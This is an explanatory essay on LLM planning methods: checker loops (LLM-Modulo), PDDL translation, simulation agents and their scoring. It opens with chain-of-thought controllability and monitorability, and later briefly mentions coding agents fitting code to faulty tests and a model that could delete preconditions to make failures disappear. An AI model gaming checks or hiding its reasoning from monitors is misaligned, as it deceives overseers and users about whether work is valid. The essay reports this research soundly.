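An agent designer may want to instruct a model to reason in the user's language, leave a customer's personal details out of its reasoning, or consider the current state before every action. CoT-Control is only a rough guide to how well models would follow such instructions, because most of the instructions it tests concern words and formatting. A model that can't avoid the word "chromosome" might still follow advice to consider two approaches before choosing one. Compliance with that kind of advice is also harder to score, since a model can mention a second approach without seriously considering it.

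Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues welcome low compliance, because a model that can't change its reasoning on request is more likely to leave visible signs of misbehaviour in it. OpenAI calls the limitation "a feature, not a bug" and treats rising scores as an early warning, which makes Astra's 60.9% a bad sign. OpenAI also found Astra's reasoning less informative to a monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, even when nobody had asked the model to hide anything, but attributes this mostly to Astra's shorter reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card for Astra's successor, is more pessimistic. He expects that OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring will soon have little value in the cases that matter most, if it still has any.

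The two aims conflict less if the designer gives instructions about the output and not about the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed 61.9% of instructions about its final answers, so a designer who wants a plan in a certain form would do better to request it as part of the answer. The model can reason in any form before it writes the plan, and a program or a person can check the plan before the agent acts on it.

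## Plans checked by outside software

A program can check a plan before an agent acts on it, regardless of how the model produced it. In LLM-Modulo, a design from 2024, a language model proposes plans and outside checkers accept them or send back errors. In a second approach, called translation, the model writes a formal description of the task in PDDL and a classical planner finds the plan. Both designs can guarantee that every plan they return is valid, but only for the task as formally described.

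### Proposing plans to a checker

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, set out the loop as follows:

1. The model reads the task and proposes a plan.
2. The model converts the plan into whatever format each checker needs.
3. The checkers test the plan. Hard checkers test correctness, such as whether every action is possible at its turn. Soft checkers judge things like style, and may be language models themselves.
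4. If every hard checker accepts the plan, the system returns it.
5. Otherwise a controller combines the errors into a new prompt and the model tries again, up to a fixed number of rounds.

The feedback can be a bare rejection, one error, a full list of errors or a suggested repair. An expert helps write the description of the domain that the checkers use, and the user helps fill in missing details of the task. Nobody prompts the model by hand between rounds, because that would take too much time and a person who knows the answer can unknowingly steer the model towards it.

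The loop is sound if its hard checkers are, but its completeness depends on what the model proposes. Suppose each proposal is valid with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The chance that ten proposals include at least one valid plan is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97.

The ten proposals are much less useful without the checker, since a user who picked one at random would still get a valid plan only 30% of the time. Even if the checker wrongly accepted only one invalid plan in ten, about 19% of the accepted plans would be invalid, because each proposal would have a 0.3 chance of being valid and a 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 chance of being invalid but accepted.

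This is why Kambhampati and colleagues don't let a language model act as a hard checker. In their group's earlier tests on graph colouring, where connected points must have different colours, GPT-4 was no better at checking solutions than at finding them. When it criticised its own answers, it did worse than with a single attempt, because it rejected correct colourings and ended with wrong ones.

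A model's successive plans for a task are not independent. In the group's 2023 experiments, GPT-4 received error messages from the plan checker VAL for up to 15 rounds. It solved 82% of tasks in Blocksworld, 70% in Logistics and about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld, the version with misleading names, up from 34.3%, 14% and 4.3% with a single attempt. Fifteen independent attempts at those single-attempt rates would have solved over 99%, about 90% and about 48%. Retrying with feedback helped a great deal on the ordinary tasks, but GPT-4 evidently kept failing on some of the same tasks even after receiving VAL's error messages.

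Kambhampati and colleagues also tried the loop on travel planning, where GPT-3.5 Turbo had produced acceptable itineraries only 0.7% of the time with the best existing prompts. In *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024), they turned the benchmark's scoring rules into checkers and allowed ten rounds. They report that performance rose to about six times the baseline, which still left most requests without an acceptable itinerary.

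### Translating the task for a planner

A translation system uses the model for language and leaves the search for a plan to a planner. In the basic version, LLM+P from 2023, the model writes the task in PDDL, a classical planner solves it, and a last step puts the plan into ordinary language. *Training the Orchestrator* (Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual translation errors, including invented predicates, badly encoded constraints, and facts missing from the starting state.

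Kambhampati and colleagues consider translating problems into a planner's language too limited a role for a language model. It restricts the task to what that language can express, and the planner's search may take too long. They also argue that separate checkers are easier to combine than separate planners. But they accept that a classical planner may use orders of magnitude less computing than their own loop on problems it can solve.

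La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, added a repair loop to translation. They released the system in December 2025 and have since updated it with newer models. It works in five steps:

1. A language model, the orchestrator, turns the request into a structured file of participants, goals and constraints.
2. It writes a first PDDL description from that file.
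3. A planner such as Fast Downward tries to solve the task, and VAL or a similar program reports errors.
4. The orchestrator reads the results and picks a module to revise the description. One module repairs syntax, for example, and another compares the constraints with the original request. The orchestrator can also write instructions for a new module to suit the task. The planner then tries again.
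5. When the orchestrator judges the task solved, or after four rounds, the system puts the plan into ordinary language.

La Malfa and colleagues call the modules agents, but they are mostly separate prompts to a language model.

In one example, Michelle, Steven and Jerry need to meet for an hour on a Monday between 9:00 and 17:00. The model lists each person's busy times and encodes them in PDDL. Only 14:30 to 15:30 suits all three, so if the encoding is correct, the planner can't return any other hour.

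The researchers compared the system with the same models answering directly. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three runs of 50 problems. The first four rows come from PlanBench and the last three from Natural Plan, a set of scheduling and travel problems.

| Task | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with the system | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
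| Depots | 21.3 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Logistics | 49.3 | 100.0 | 96.8 | 97.5 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 97.3 |
| Logistics with obscured names | 7.3 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 97.3 |
| Calendar scheduling | 82.9 | 85.3 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| Meeting planning | 85.3 | 81.3 | 84.4 | 84.0 |
| Trip planning | 5.3 | 3.3 | 98.4 | 98.0 |

On PlanBench, the system also raised GPT-5-mini's average from 76.6% to 91.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 74.7% to 89.7%. For Gemini 3 Flash, the two methods differed by only 0.1 points.

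On its own, GPT-5.4 averaged about 28% on PlanBench, far below the smaller and older GPT-5-mini. La Malfa and colleagues don't explain why. The model may have run with little or no reasoning, in which case much of its 70-point gain only makes up for a poor setting.

The scoring is also less strict than one might expect for formal planning, because GPT-5-mini judged whether each final plan, written in ordinary language, matched a reference answer. La Malfa and colleagues warn that such a judge may be unable to solve the task, and that some calendar problems have several correct answers but only one listed.

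### When the machinery is worth having

With every model, the system scored between about 90% and 98% on PlanBench, so the gain depended mainly on how well the model did alone. Gemini 3 Flash already scored that high without it. Stronger models have less to gain on tasks of this size, and Gemini 3.1 Pro could match dedicated planners on much larger tasks without any tools. Outside PlanBench, the system sometimes made results worse. On Sokoban, Gemini's success rate fell from 78% to 20% in one comparison and from 76% to 68% in another.

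The extra model calls also cost money. The system ran an average of about 2.2 modules per task on PlanBench and 3.2 on Natural Plan. Mangannavar and colleagues, who built on it, put the cost of orchestration at about $0.18 per PlanBench task with GPT-5-mini (4.8 model calls in all) and $0.06 with Gemini 3 Flash (3.7 calls). At those rates, GPT-5-mini's gain of 15 points comes to about $1.20 for each additional task solved. Gemini's gain of 0.1 points would come to $60, though a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

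Mangannavar and colleagues cut the cost with HALO, which replaces the orchestrator with a small model, Llama 3 8B. They trained it on runs that had ended in a plan the checker accepted, teaching it to pick the same module at each point. Fixed rules handle the obvious choices, such as calling the syntax module after a syntax error. Orchestration costs about $0.004 per task, though most repair modules still call a language model.

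Checking first and repairing only when necessary makes more sense for a model as reliable as Gemini 3 Flash. If someone has already written a trustworthy PDDL description of the domain, VAL can test the model's plan without another model call. Gemini would need a second attempt on only about 2% of these tasks. The average success rate might hardly change, but the user would know which plans had failed, which could matter far more than two percentage points if a bad plan would switch off a live server.

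A planner's complete search can prove that the described task has no solution, which repeated proposals cannot do, but the planner may run out of time first. Mangannavar and colleagues discarded runs that timed out because they could not tell whether the task was impossible or only too large.

### A valid plan for the wrong task

VAL and the planner work only from the description of the world, so an error in the description can cause an error in the plan that checking against that same description will not reveal.

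A small ferry problem shows how. Hirsch, Uziel and Anaby-Tavor (2024), in *What's the Plan? Evaluating and Developing Planning-Aware Techniques for Language Models*, use a ferry that carries one car at a time between two docks. The ferry and car 1 start at dock 1, car 2 starts at dock 2, and the goal is to swap the cars. To board a car, the ferry must be at the same dock. Suppose the model leaves out this precondition when it translates the task. These are the shortest plans under each description:

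| Step | Correct description | Description without the precondition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Board car 1 at dock 1 | Board car 2 at dock 2 |
| 2 | Sail to dock 2 | Unload car 2 at dock 1 |
| 3 | Unload car 1 at dock 2 | Board car 1 at dock 1 |
| 4 | Board car 2 at dock 2 | Sail to dock 2 |
| 5 | Sail to dock 1 | Unload car 1 at dock 2 |
| 6 | Unload car 2 at dock 1 | – |

The five-step plan fails at its first action in the real world, because the ferry is at dock 1 and car 2 is at dock 2. VAL accepts the plan because the faulty description doesn't forbid that action. Every plan that would really work has at least six steps, so a planner that looks for the shortest plan will always choose one that relies on the omission.

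The checker establishes only that a plan is valid according to the description of the task. To conclude that the plan is valid in the world, someone also has to establish that the description contains every real precondition, gives the effects and starting state correctly, and has a goal that includes everything the user wants. If the description contains an extra precondition, the planner can miss plans that would work or report that a solvable task is impossible. Enforcing the order of execution doesn't make up for an inaccurate description, as an agent made to follow the five-step plan exactly would still be stuck at the dock.

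LLM-Modulo has the same weakness if its domain description is wrong, but the description stays fixed while the model revises its plans, so an expert can check it once for a whole domain. In La Malfa and colleagues' system, the model revises the description itself, and it could make a planning failure go away by deleting a precondition. The researchers seem to have anticipated this, because they instruct the adaptable module to preserve hard constraints and to encode a contradictory request as contradictory instead of silently changing the task. These instructions are sensible, but a language model may not follow them.

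The trip-planning results look like a failure of this kind. The reference answers count a day of travel between two cities as a day spent in both, while GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 counted it only for the city of departure. If GPT-5.4 did the same, this would help explain why it scored 5.3% alone and 3.3% with the system, since a planner can't correct a misunderstanding about how days are counted. La Malfa and colleagues consider the benchmark's wording ambiguous, so the models' interpretation may have been reasonable.

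Scores also depend on what researchers count as success. Mangannavar and colleagues count a task as solved when the checker accepts the plan under the description that the model wrote, a test the five-step ferry plan would pass. HALO scored 94.9% on PlanBench and 88.8% on Natural Plan by this measure. For GPT-5-mini as orchestrator, they report 91.6% and 51.5%, which match the figures La Malfa and colleagues obtained by comparing plans with reference answers. If the GPT-5-mini figures come from that stricter comparison, much of HALO's 37-point lead on Natural Plan may be due to easier scoring.

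### Describing the task without checking the plan

Some methods use part of this approach without the checker. In *Model-First Reasoning LLM Agents*, Kumar and Rana (2025) prompt a model in two stages. The model first lists the problem's entities, the properties that can change, the possible actions with their preconditions and effects, and the constraints, without suggesting a solution. It then writes a plan using only that description. Kumar and Rana argue that many planning failures come more from an incomplete picture of the problem than from faulty reasoning about it.

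Their test can't settle that. They gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other models tasks such as scheduling medication and allocating resources, then rated selected answers themselves. They rated constraint violations "medium" for chain-of-thought, "medium-low" for ReAct and "low" for Model-First Reasoning. They give no success rates, and their expectations could easily have affected the result because they chose the examples. The closest measured comparison comes from Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' experiment, in which the Step-Back prompt asked for a list of constraints before the plan. Step-Back's average success rate was only about four points higher than direct prompting's, a smaller gain than chain-of-thought's. However, Step-Back doesn't ask for states and actions, so Model-First Reasoning might do better.

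Model-First Reasoning is neither sound nor complete. The model may omit a constraint from its description, as in translation, or write a plan that breaks the constraints it listed. A person can read the description and look for both kinds of error. To rule out the second kind, someone would have to put the description into a formal language and run a checker, which would make the method a version of LLM-Modulo.

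*SimuRA* (Deng, Hou and colleagues, 2025) presents a design for general-purpose agents that uses a language model to predict the results of actions, and tests it on web browsing. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of language models as simulators, describes the general pattern, in which the agent proposes several actions, the model predicts the result of each, and a scoring rule selects the best. SimuRA summarizes the current state in ordinary language and scores the predicted states before acting on the real page. In FLARE's main tests, by contrast, the simulated moves were exact.

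SimuRA succeeded on 32.2% of flight searches, while an existing open-web agent never did. The two agents differ in many ways, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of simulation. A better comparison is with a matched agent that chose its actions without simulating them. Of the several types of task tested, SimuRA gained most on one where it completed 124% more tasks than the matched agent. If that type was flight searches, the matched agent would have succeeded about 14% of the time. Sailing Lab's *SiRA*, the project page under the system's newer name, argues that simulation carries over to new environments better than learned reactions do. That may be true, but these tests all took place in a web browser.

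An action that SimuRA simulates may be impossible or may not have the predicted effect. Hirsch and colleagues measured how often models got such predictions right in five planning domains. GPT-4 Turbo correctly described the state after a series of actions 69% of the time, and picked the one possible action out of four 71% of the time. The models sometimes described an object as being in two places at once, or a door as still locked after an action had unlocked it. Accuracy fell steeply as the number of actions grew. Newer models are surely better at this, but a web page can change in ways that no model could predict from what it has seen. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) describes a related agent that simulates within its chain-of-thought. For web questions, its developers cut the plans in its training data to two steps because the results of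 actions were so uncertain.

In SimPlan, a system by Hirsch and colleagues, planning software rather than the language model works out which actions are possible and what state follows each one. A small language model only ranks the possible actions. The search can return to options it hasn't explored, so a bad ranking can slow it or use up its step limit, but can't put an impossible action into the plan. Like every other guarantee here, this assumes that the description is right.

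### Goals that resist formal description

PDDL suits tasks such as making deliveries and stacking blocks because their goals can be written as lists of facts. Nobody can write such a list for a moving speech or an enjoyable wedding. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that a wedding plan may look complete because its reader never tries to carry it out. Conflicts between its steps would only appear when someone tried to follow the plan.

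Kambhampati argued in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) that people more easily mistake a language model for as good a critic as any other on tasks where no sound checker can exist. In graph colouring, a program immediately exposed GPT-4's bad criticism. No such program exists for essays, so a study that reports improvement after self-criticism depends on somebody's opinion of the essays.

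The model's opinion can still be useful. Aghzal, Plaku and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Large Language Models for Automated Planning* that models learn a good deal about people's preferences from human writing, and can judge qualities that are hard to state explicitly. LLM-Modulo uses models as soft checkers for such qualities. For a holiday plan, hard checkers can test the budget, while a model judges whether the trip sounds relaxing. The guarantee then covers only the budget, so a trip that passes both tests may still be exhausting.

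Many practical tasks can be checked only partly. Software tests can serve as hard checkers, but they cover only the behaviour that the people who wrote them thought of. Liu and colleagues' coding agents sometimes fitted their code to a faulty test, much as a planner exploits a missing precondition. An agent in an unfamiliar house or on the open web knows only part of the starting state, while ordinary PDDL treats every fact missing from the description as false. Software can still check each step against what the agent knows, but the agent has to look again and revise the description as it goes.
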